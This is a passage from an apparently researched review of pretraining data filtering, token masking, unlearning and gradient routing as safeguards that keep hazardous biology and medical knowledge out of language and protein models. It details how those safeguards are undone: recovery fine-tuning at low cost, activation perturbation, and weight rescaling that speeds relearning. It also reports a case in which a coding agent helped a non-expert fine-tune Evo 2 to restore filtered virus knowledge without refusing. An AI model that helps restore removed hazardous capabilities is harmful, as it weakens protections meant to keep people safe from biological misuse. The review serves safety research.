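O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a model falsehoods would make its ignorance harder to reverse than filtering alone. They were encouraged by earlier work at Anthropic that had changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology forget set in two ways. The mild version swapped names, numbers and technical terms for wrong ones that a non-expert would not notice. The drastic version changed the text radically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. They then mixed each version into the annealing data of a model trained with the strong filter.

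Compared with filtering alone, adding the false documents slightly slowed relearning when O'Brien and colleagues measured it with multiple-choice questions. Under the other attacks and question formats, the false documents did not help and often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions.

Training on false virology should not teach a model true virology, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest two other explanations. They suspect that the rewritten papers familiarised the model with the vocabulary of biology, which helped it spot the likely answer without knowing the facts. This is plausible because a model can guess the answers to many WMDP questions from the options. They also suspect that the model never came to believe the false statements, because Claude rewrote each paper separately and the versions were inconsistent with one another. Documents with one consistent false account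 might work better, but O'Brien and colleagues did not try this.

### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the work went into choosing a classifier, and the team compared six methods. The method that used the least compute searched for the names of dangerous substances and agents. The one that used the most had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against written rules. Another used a "canary" model specialised in hazardous text. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the canary's training data.

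They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. For the hazardous ones, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions. For the harmless ones, the ordinary version answered MMLU questions on chemistry and biology. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and is low if either precision or recall is low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules had the highest F1, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples. It reached 0.94, and they used it for the filtering. By comparison, the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues has an F1 of 0.61 on its own test set.

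They pretrained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data with the same number of examples. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

By the same calculation, the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed about 46% of the above-chance accuracy on the full set of biology questions. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differ. Without filtering, Anthropic's models already knew little of the tested material, so their drop of under three percentage points is weak evidence of what the filter would do to a stronger model. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in natural science, code, prose or general knowledge at that threshold. Results for mathematics were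 noisier, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others. Chen and colleagues do not state the size of the models or how much text the filter removed, and they left tests of resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Their most useful result may be the failure of a two-step filter, which ran the small classifier first and then the one with the highest F1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules. The combined filter slightly raised the models' score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones on which the classifier had done so well. A developer therefore cannot choose a filter by its F1 on generated text alone. The only conclusive test is to pretrain a model on the filtered corpus, which is the expensive step.

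### Labelling individual tokens

Hazardous information often sits in a sentence or two of an otherwise harmless document. A document filter then has to either delete the whole document or keep the hazardous text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French, apparently from short French quotations in them.

In the paper's corpus of educational web pages, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting them would therefore remove as much non-medical text as medical text, and would leave the medical tokens scattered through the other 82% of documents.

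Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly by the topics of the medical exams they later used as tests. Their definition includes diagnosis, treatment, human physiology and virology, but excludes psychology, public health and childcare. Matching the definition to the tests probably makes the filter look somewhat better than it would for a target with no existing exam.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents. Whether "virus" is a medical word, for example, depends on whether the text is about influenza or computers. No large collection of token labels existed, so Rathi and Radford made their own with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Individual features often correspond to recognisable topics. They labelled the tokens in four steps.

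1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. One language model wrote a description of each feature and another judged whether the description was medical. After they had discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.

2. They ran Gemma on sample text and marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly, at four or more standard deviations above their average. They required two because a single broad feature, such as one for health in general, often responds to words from biochemistry.

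3. They extended the labels to neighbouring tokens. If a token stood next to a medical one and at least one medical feature was active on it, they marked it too, and they repeated this until nothing changed. This lets the filter catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than just its last word.

4. Running a 9-billion-parameter model and an autoencoder over an entire corpus would cost too much, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It saw 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

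The small classifier combines a left-to-right and a right-to-left language model, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. A linear function turns their combined activations into a probability that the token is medical. The classifier has 224 million parameters and reached an F1 of 0.894 on test documents. The same linear function on top of ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters and was not trained specially for this kind of text, reached 0.812.

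### Masking and removing tokens

Once every token has a label, there are two ways to keep the model from learning the medical ones. Rathi and Radford tried both. The first, loss masking, leaves the text intact but ignores the model's errors on medical tokens:

L = −(1/*N*) · Σ *m*ₜ · log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *m*ₜ is 0 if that token is medical and 1 otherwise, and *N* is the number of tokens that count toward the loss. In a sentence such as "The surgeon inserted the catheter and went to lunch", training never rewards the model for predicting "catheter". But the word is still in the input when the model predicts "and went to lunch", so the model may learn something about it from its context.

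The second method, removal, masks the loss and also replaces each medical token in the input with a special placeholder. The model never receives those tokens, but it has to learn from sentences with missing words.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models with filters that deleted between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any given loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology text than the document-filtered models, so token filtering can suppress medical knowledge to the same degree with less harm to biology knowledge.

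They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how filtering scales. For the largest models, the compute slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filter, because filtered models improve more slowly on medical text as they grow. If the losses of unfiltered and filtered models fall with training compute *C* as

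unfiltered loss = *a* · *C*^(−α)  and  filtered loss = *b* · *C*^(−β),  with β < α,

then the slowdown grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − β/α). With α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, for example, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown about six times larger.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the trend. The smallest unfiltered model in the series used very roughly a thousandth of the compute of the largest, so the unfiltered model that would match the filtered one's loss seems to be smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained, and they had to extend the line through their unfiltered models to estimate the figure. They also point out that loss on medical text overstates the effect of loss masking in particular, because masking acts directly on that loss.

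For this reason they also fine-tuned their largest models to answer questions and then tested them. Models with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on American licensing questions and on the medical part of MMLU. They also lost a little in biology but nothing noticeable in other sciences or the humanities.

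The difference was larger for free-text answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged replies to common health questions for correctness, relevance and fluency. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the drop. In the main text, answers from token-filtered models are 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent than those of the unfiltered model, but the caption to the chart of the same results gives up to 20 times and 3 times. Document filtering had a smaller effect by either account. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also named food but gave the wrong microbes, and the model with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from COVID, all three filtered models gave answers that treated "cold" at least partly as a reference to temperature.

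The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained a linear classifier on the models' activations to identify medical tokens, and it worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, especially at larger sizes. Distinguishing neurology from infectious disease was much harder with the token-filtered models, which seem to represent medicine as a single unfamiliar subject with little internal detail. This broad distinction between medical and other text is useful for teaching them to refuse medical questions.

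### How much accurate labels matter

Label noise weakens a filter quickly. Rathi and Radford showed this by flipping a share *r* of their classifier's labels at random, from medical to non-medical and the reverse. If the classifier agrees with the original labels on a share *a* of tokens, the error rate after flipping is

error = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

Their best classifier had *a* = 0.89, so its error rate was already 11% before any flipping. Flipping 5% of labels raises this to about 15%. The slowdown on medical text dropped steeply with the first small increases in error and then levelled off, so slightly worse labels hurt an already good filter most. The more accurate of their earlier classifiers also generally made better filters when each filtered the same share of tokens.

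Lowering the classifier's threshold can partly compensate for poor labels. Even a mediocre classifier usually gives medical tokens higher scores than harmless ones, so a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text and only part of the rest. A large enough model can learn the non-medical subjects from what is left. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters led to higher medical loss at a given loss on other text. They also made the models worse at everything for a given amount of training, so a developer with poor labels needs more compute to reach the same performance. Random label flips are harder to compensate for, since they let medical tokens through regardless of their scores. Gradient routing instead relies on the model itself to sort some of the text that lacks a correct label.

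Token filters can be trained on coarser labels. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on sentence or document labels, giving each token the label of the text around it. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on sparse autoencoder labels, although the gap widened somewhat with model size. They also used a weak 13-million-parameter classifier to label the training data for a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one at the token level but did worse at the document level. These results matter for real hazards, where a small open model may have no suitable features and experts may have time to label only documents.

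Even a perfect classifier would find only text about a subject, and other text may also contribute to the capability. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), filtering is among the most durable defences available, but research has not yet established which training content produces which capabilities. Rathi and Radford suggest selecting text by its measured influence on a capability, but none of these studies has done this for a whole corpus. They also warn that the favourable trend with model size could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

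Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began loss masking only after 40% of pretraining, the filter was about ten times less effective than when they masked from the start, so a developer cannot save money by filtering only the last part of the corpus. They argue that a company could filter throughout and then train the missing subject back in, which would produce an unrestricted version for approved users without training from scratch. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) counts the ability to produce both versions in one training run as an advantage of methods like gradient routing.

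### The price of relearning medicine

Rathi and Radford also measured how much recovery fine-tuning would restore what their filters had kept out. They trained each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model, and used whichever learning rate got there fastest. For comparison, they applied RMU to an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. (Their introduction rounds the last figure down to 10.)

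RMU had looked far stronger before the attack, when the RMU model's loss on medical text was 10.73, three times that of the model with token removal. But its loss fell steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. This is what one would expect if RMU hides knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn it. Larger models of every kind needed less recovery training as a share of their pretraining, and the share fell fastest for RMU.

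An independent group has since repeated part of the comparison and found a smaller advantage for token removal. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used document filtering and token removal as baselines for its own method, with the same kind of corpus and the same target subject. In its models, token removal required 1.26 times as many recovery tokens as document filtering at 113 million parameters and 2.16 times as many at about 1 billion. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of nearly 9 at 1.8 billion. Model size may explain some of the difference, since the ratio grows with scale in both studies, and filter strength and training method may also contribute. *DETER*'s result for RMU is not comparable, because it applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data.

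The replication also complicates the claim that token filtering is more selective. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much each method raised the models' loss when predicting the correct answers to exam questions. At about 1 billion parameters, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 in medicine and 0.44 in biology, while token removal raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token removal therefore suppressed medicine more than twice as much, but damaged biology more in almost the same proportion. The smaller models show the same pattern. Glarou and Jaggi tested each method at only one strength per model size, so their results don't show whether a stricter document filter would have damaged biology more than token removal for the same medical loss. Rathi and Radford provide better evidence on that question because they tested many filter strengths, though they measured loss on running text rather than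 exam answers.

In absolute terms, relearning took little data with either filter. The billion-parameter model with token removal needed about 0.23 million tokens of medical text, roughly the length of two novels, to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers. The one with document filtering needed 0.10 million. Matching that loss is a lenient standard for recovery, since a model can reduce its loss partly by learning how such papers are written, without learning the medicine in them.

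## How well filtered models resist relearning

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the WMDP forget papers, then measured recovery by the models' scores on the biology questions instead of by loss. In a blog post about the work, they call a filter tamper-resistant if the model still scores below the unfiltered model after the attack. They do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, but they hope it will work against people who have little of it.

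### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The attack made two passes over the forget papers, 305 million tokens in total. The exam questions came from the same body of papers, which favored the attacker. Each step used 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the attack took about 9,300 steps, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as "up to 10,000". They ran it four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training only LoRA adapters, and averaged the results. By their count, no earlier fine-tuning attack on an open-weight language model with at least a billion parameters had used as many steps or distinct examples.

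Every model's score rose, but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one until the end. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to its old level after a small part of the training. O'Brien and colleagues plotted these results as curves but gave no table of final scores. They reported that filtering's advantage over methods applied after training was more than a factor of ten.

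The researchers repeated the procedure with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the model had received no hazardous text. The filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard by accident. Because Wikipedia articles are unlikely to teach advanced virology, the results are also good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and that the filtered models lacked it.

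A third attack altered the model's activations rather than its weights. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a disturbance to five layers that would make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same disturbance to new questions. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but failed under cloze scoring. The researchers suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for picking an option. On multiple choice, the best defence against this attack was circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour.

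How much protection does this amount to? The computing is cheap. Fine-tuning takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one full-parameter run needed about

6 × 6.86 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or some ten hours on one data-centre GPU, at a cost of around $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for very little. They expect the data to be the obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, from which they infer that a good fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. That inference is loose, because the $200,000 also paid for writing the exam, and they note that nobody understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects the strength of the attack.

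### Removing viruses from protein models

The training data for some biological models is free. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict masked letters in these strings, and biologists use its probabilities to help judge which mutations would damage a protein. In October 2026, researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which tests whether the effects of filtering last in such models.

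They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used open-weight model family. Public databases record each protein's source organism, so they could filter by source without a text classifier. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the sequences. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, which made up 0.9%.

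The filters worked, and worked better on larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with viral proteins filtered out. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Filtering therefore removed roughly two thirds of the gain from scale on viral proteins, although the uncertainty is wide because the test had only 31 viral datasets. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had learned best.

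The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 434,907 viral sequences and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. On average, all of them recovered. At 3 billion parameters, matching the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or $47 to $79 of GPU time. This is a range because they tested that model at only four points during fine-tuning. Restoring smaller models took fewer operations, with 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ at 650 million parameters and under 0.5 × 10¹⁸ at 150 million.

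These prices are for the slowest group to recover, which is mostly viruses that infect bacteria. In the 650-million-parameter model, predictions for proteins from listed dangerous pathogens recovered for about a third of the price, and predictions for those from other human-infecting viruses recovered before the first test. The attack slightly worsened the models' predictions for non-viral proteins. The estimates leave out the cost of finding the data, but this matters little because most of the data is public. They are also based on a single training run per model.

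Training on harmless data also had some effect. Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between its viral mutation score and that of the original unfiltered model, or 33% on a second set of measurements. This differs from the WikiText result, probably because the measurements taught the model the same task it was tested on. An unfiltered model given the same training improved further and stayed ahead.

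The attacker also doesn't need much skill. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes how a person without expertise in biology used a coding agent, Claude Code, to fine-tune Evo 2. Evo 2 is a model of DNA sequences, and its developers had filtered human-infecting viruses out of its training data. The work took one weekend, and the agent never refused. GovAI thinks the resulting risk is most likely low because other public models already outperform Evo 2. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the missing ability came back.

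### Why language and protein models might differ

The table sets these results beside the document-filtering test by Glarou and Jaggi.

| Filtered model | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens | Matched the unfiltered model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 1 billion parameters | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | Yes |
| Protein, 3 billion | Predicting mutations in viruses | 260 to 390 million | Yes |
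| Protein, 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | 790 million to 1.3 billion | Yes |
| Language, 6.9 billion | Biology exam score | 305 million | No |

The ten-thousand-step attack and the $80 attack used similar amounts of computing. The protein researchers write that undoing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100. But that is the price of the attack O'Brien and colleagues ran, which did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one. The price of a full recovery is unknown.

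O'Brien and colleagues may have stopped fine-tuning too soon. They used about 0.04 tokens per parameter, while the protein model needed 0.26 or more to recover its loss. They did not report a longer run on the same papers, which would test this. A short budget cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the protein model recovered its ability to predict mutations with less compute than the language-model attack used.

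The protein researchers gave their model back every viral sequence they had removed, except those kept for testing. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed about 34 million web documents, but their attack fine-tuned the model on 24,453 papers. Most of the removed documents were probably harmless, but some would have taught background that makes a virology paper easier to learn from. Lacking that background may have slowed recovery, but no one has tested this by fine-tuning on the removed documents as well as the papers.

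Some experiments have tested whether model size affects relearning, with conflicting results. Larger protein models needed more tokens to recover, because filtering had left them further behind. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a filtered language model nine times as large needed slightly fewer tokens, 0.10 million instead of 0.13 million. Size alone therefore does not explain why the 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted relearning.

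The choice of measure probably matters most when comparing the two language-model studies, where one model matched its target after 0.10 million tokens and another missed a different target after 3,000 times as many. It explains less about the protein model, which recovered a practical skill sooner than its loss. But that skill is close to what fine-tuning trains, because the researchers compute the mutation score directly from the probabilities the model gives to masked letters, and related proteins share patterns the model can learn from many examples. An exam question about virology, however, may depend on a fact that appears in one paper, which the model saw twice. If this difference explains the results, filtering would protect isolated facts better than general patterns. Tracking both loss and exam scores on one filtered model through a single long attack would help settle the question.

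Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make filtered models slower to relearn. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed medical documents. In a billion-parameter model, this increased the amount of training text needed for recovery about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The model's general ability fell slightly, and its performance on biology fell more.

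### Why missing information does not guarantee slow relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no information about a subject does not necessarily take a long time to learn it. How fast a model learns depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what it can already do.

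One of their examples has just two weights, *a* and *b*. The model receives an input *x* that is either 1 or −1, it outputs *a* · *b* · *x*, and the right answer is *x*. The loss and its gradients are

L = ½(*ab* − 1)²,  ∂L/∂*a* = (*ab* − 1) · *b*,  ∂L/∂*b* = (*ab* − 1) · *a*

When *a* = 0, the output is always zero whether *b* is 1 or 0, so the two models behave identically on release. If *b* = 1, the gradient is −1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes the model perfect. If *b* = 0, both gradients are zero, so this kind of training never changes the model.

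Rosati and colleagues turn this into a limit on guarantees. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about another. They apply it in two ways: to the link between a model's weights and the excluded data, and to the link between its internal activations and the right answers. Rewriting a model's weights without changing what it computes leaves both values the same. Suppose someone offers a guarantee *B*, computed only from the information in a model, that recovery takes at least *B* steps. All equivalent versions of the model get the same *B*, so it has to hold for the quickest of them:

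*B* ≤ the smallest number of recovery steps among all equivalent versions

A model like the first one above can have zero information in both senses and still recover in one step, so zero information alone does not guarantee that a model will need more than one step to recover.

The proof concerns what information can guarantee, and Rosati and colleagues say that filtering may still slow an attack in practice. Their first measure is narrower than the word "information" suggests, because it captures only whether the weights depend on a particular set of excluded documents. A model could score zero and still have learned much of the same material from other sources.

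### Rewriting the filtered model

Transformers allow many such rewritings. Each attention head multiplies its input by one set of weights to form "queries" and by another to form "keys". The product of the two determines which earlier tokens the head draws on. Multiplying the query weights by a number α and dividing the key weights by α leaves that product, and therefore the model's output, unchanged.

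Rewriting the weights does change training. With α = 8, the stored key weights are an eighth of their former size, and their gradients are eight times larger because the larger queries multiply the keys. A given step therefore moves the key weights eight times as far, so their relative change is 64 times what it was. For the query weights, the relative change is 1/64 of what it was. The rewriting takes one pass through the weights and no data.

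Rosati and colleagues tried this on the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues released. They fine-tuned on 1,173 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, kept 100 for testing, and made one pass of 293 updates. The results are averages over three runs, except the last column, which gives the median.

| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
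|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rewritten filtered model learned its training questions as well as the unfiltered one did. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is "simply" an artefact of how the weights are written, and that filtering may add little or no resistance. They later limit this conclusion to the runs and budget they tested, which is closer to what the experiment supports.

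The rewritten filtered model still trailed on held-out questions, at 54.0% against 60.0%. Held-out accuracy is the better measure of regained knowledge, because accuracy on the training questions partly reflects memorised answers. But there were only 100 held-out questions, and a gap of six is too small to show either that a difference remains or that it has nearly gone. The set also included questions whose answers models can guess from the options, so some of the improvement may be better guessing.

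The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but did not report the unfiltered one at α = 8, which might have learned faster too. This omission matters a great deal for the claim that filtering makes no difference once both models are written in their most favourable form, but little to an attacker who only wants to reach the unfiltered model's level. They also used plain gradient descent at one fixed learning rate, and note that other training methods need their own analysis, since a method that adjusts the step for each weight could shrink or alter the effect. Their attack does not repeat the original test by O'Brien and colleagues, because it trained the model on exam questions for 293 small updates rather than on scientific papers for thousands of larger ones.

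The slowed unfiltered model took 225 updates to reach 60% on the training questions even though it began with the knowledge intact, so slow learning does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. However, the result is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning may have damaged the model as well as slowing it. Its held-out score was 42.7%, well below the 52.8% that O'Brien and colleagues measured for the same model on the full question set before any attack.

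A smaller experiment by Rosati and colleagues shows the same for unlearning. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles by topic, then to lose the distinction between two of the topics. The model needed 280 updates to relearn the distinction, but only 25 after a rewriting with α = 32, although this was a single run. Copies that had never learned the distinction learned it in about 75 updates, while the unlearned models averaged 252. The comparison is imperfect because those copies were worse at the other topics, but it makes relearning speed harder to use as a test of whether knowledge is hidden or gone. Testers would need to try several equivalent versions of each model, and several learning rates, before concluding much from a difference in speed.

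O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Before this criticism, their blog post had asked others to stress-test the models and look for conditions in which filtering provides less resistance. Rosati and colleagues have found a step that an attacker could add with little effort. It is still unknown whether that step would close the gap in the original attack, with 305 million tokens of papers and both models rewritten for speed.

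## Routing a capability into removable parameters

A filter removes only the hazardous text it detects, and the model trains on whatever it misses. Gradient routing confines the effect of text labelled for forgetting to a reserved part of the network, which the developer later deletes. Cloud and colleagues expected the reserved part to absorb much of the effect of unlabelled hazardous text as well.

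### Masking gradients in a small network

Take a network with two hidden units, A and B, and suppose the developer plans to delete B. Unit A has an incoming weight *a*₁ and an outgoing weight *a*₂, and B has *b*₁ and *b*₂. For an input *x* and a right answer *t*, the output and the loss are

*y* = *a*₂ · *a*₁ · *x* + *b*₂ · *b*₁ · *x*,  L = ½(*y* − *t*)²

The gradients for A's weights are

∂L/∂*a*₁ = (*y* − *t*) · *a*₂ · *x*,  ∂L/∂*a*₂ = (*y* − *t*) · *a*₁ · *x*

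and those for B have the same form. Let *x* = 1, let both incoming weights be 1 and both outgoing weights 0.5, so that the output is 1. A forget example arrives with *t* = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training would raise both outgoing weights to 0.6 and both incoming weights to 1.05.

Gradient routing multiplies each gradient by a mask before the update, here 0 for A's weights and 1 for B's. Only B changes, and the output rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.05 = 1.13. If the developer then ablates B, which means setting its weights to zero, the output is 0.5, the same as if the network had never trained on the example.

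In a large network, the training program computes gradients backwards from the loss, one connection at a time. Cloud and colleagues give every connection a mask weight α that can differ from one piece of text to the next. If *g*(*p*) is the gradient at a point *p* in the network, then

*g*(*p*) = Σ α(*p*, *q*) · *g*(*q*) · ∂*q*/∂*p*

where the sum runs over the points *q* that *p* feeds into. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks learning through a connection, a fraction slows it, and a negative weight reverses it. The masks act only on the backward pass, so the model still uses all its units to make predictions.

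### Removing trees from children's stories

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data.

1. Expand: they added 64 MLP units to each of the model's first five layers.

2. Route: they trained the model from scratch. Words typical of the forget stories updated the new units normally, but had a mask weight as low as −0.75 in the original units of those layers, which pushed the original units away from predicting them. The word "tree" got this treatment in full, "bird" got about 40% of it, and "room" got none.

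3. Ablate: they deleted the new units and fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories, usually for one or two steps, to repair the damage.

They then varied the share of forget stories that were labeled and treated the rest as retain stories. When all forget stories were labeled, data filtering best resisted recovery fine-tuning on 64 forget stories, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU once they corrected for its general damage to the model. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering both before and after the fine-tuning.

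However, gradient routing raised the retain loss, which grew with the amount of text routed. In some printed samples, a filtered model asked to continue a story about a big oak tree wrote fluently about an oak named Bob who goes to a shop to buy thread. Given the same prompt, a model with an ablated region produced broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy", and it made similar slips in a story about a kind girl.

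An early reader objected that the experiment lacked simple baselines, such as fine-tuning an ordinary model on retain stories alone and letting it forget the rest, or adding a small amount of gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict forget stories worse. The team pointed to a control model in the paper's appendix that had the same extra units, deletion and fine-tuning, but no routing. Deleting the extra units hardly changed the control model's loss, so the routing must have caused the effect. This settled the question about retain-only fine-tuning. The team also argued that RMU could stand in for gradient ascent, but the reader did not accept this because RMU seemed easier to reverse. The team agreed that more comparisons would be useful.

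The method worked less cleanly on a 0.7-billion-parameter model trained on web text. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", into 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those units raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology papers but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it did more damage to general ability than to biology. A short fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the damage. They then tried a very weak attack, training the model for up to 20 steps on two of the biology papers. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on such papers and 0.03 above it on web text. The gap on biology was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

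### Why unlabelled text might go to the right place

Cloud and colleagues attribute the results with missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled forget text builds features in the reserved part of the network. These features also activate on similar unlabelled text and help the model predict it. Because the model then makes smaller errors on that text, its other weights change less.

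The two-unit network shows how this could work. Suppose training on labelled examples has already raised *b*₂ to 1.4, so the output is 1.9. The network then trains on a forget example that has no label and is therefore not masked. The error is −0.1 instead of the −1 it would have been without the earlier training, so the gradients for A's weights are a tenth as large. A therefore learns little from the example, even though no mask blocks its updates.

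Absorption requires the reserved part to be active while the model trains on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested this with DEMix, an earlier design that gives each subject its own MLP in every layer and uses only one at a time. The MLP for retain stories had to predict the unlabelled forget stories by itself, so it learned them. Deleting the MLP for forget stories therefore removed nothing unless every forget story had a label.

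Another experiment suggests that the reserved part can also absorb related material. The team trained a 303-million-parameter model and, for the token "California", allowed learning through only one of the numbers that pass between layers 6 and 18. After training, the token most closely associated with that number was "California", followed by other forms of the name and then by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", none of which the team had routed. This could help with hazards that nobody has fully listed, but a developer who wanted to remove only California would regard it as damage.

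### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues changed the method in December 2025 to reduce the damage and the leaks. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves some attention heads and MLP units in every layer and handles text in one of three ways.

| Text | Part of the network used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | All | Reserved part only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
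| Labelled retain | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |

Training on retain text teaches the model to work without the reserved parameters, so ablating them should disrupt it less. Developers need to apply the retain label only to text they are confident about. They can leave doubtful documents unlabelled, so that the reserved parameters can still absorb any dangerous capability the model learns from them.

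Shilov and colleagues also applied the mask in a different place. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, which has two drawbacks in the two-unit network. First, setting the gradient at A's activation to zero protects only A's incoming weight, *a*₁, whose gradient passes through the activation. The gradient for the outgoing weight *a*₂, (*y* − *t*) · *a*₁ · *x*, does not pass through it, so forget text still changes *a*₂.

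The other drawback appears when there are earlier layers. The signal they receive is normally

(*y* − *t*) · (*a*₂*a*₁ + *b*₂*b*₁)

Masking A's activation removes the first product, which halves the signal in the example. The reserved weights in earlier layers are then trained on an inaccurate measure of their effect on the output. Selective Gradient Masking avoids both problems by computing every gradient as usual and then discarding those for protected weights.

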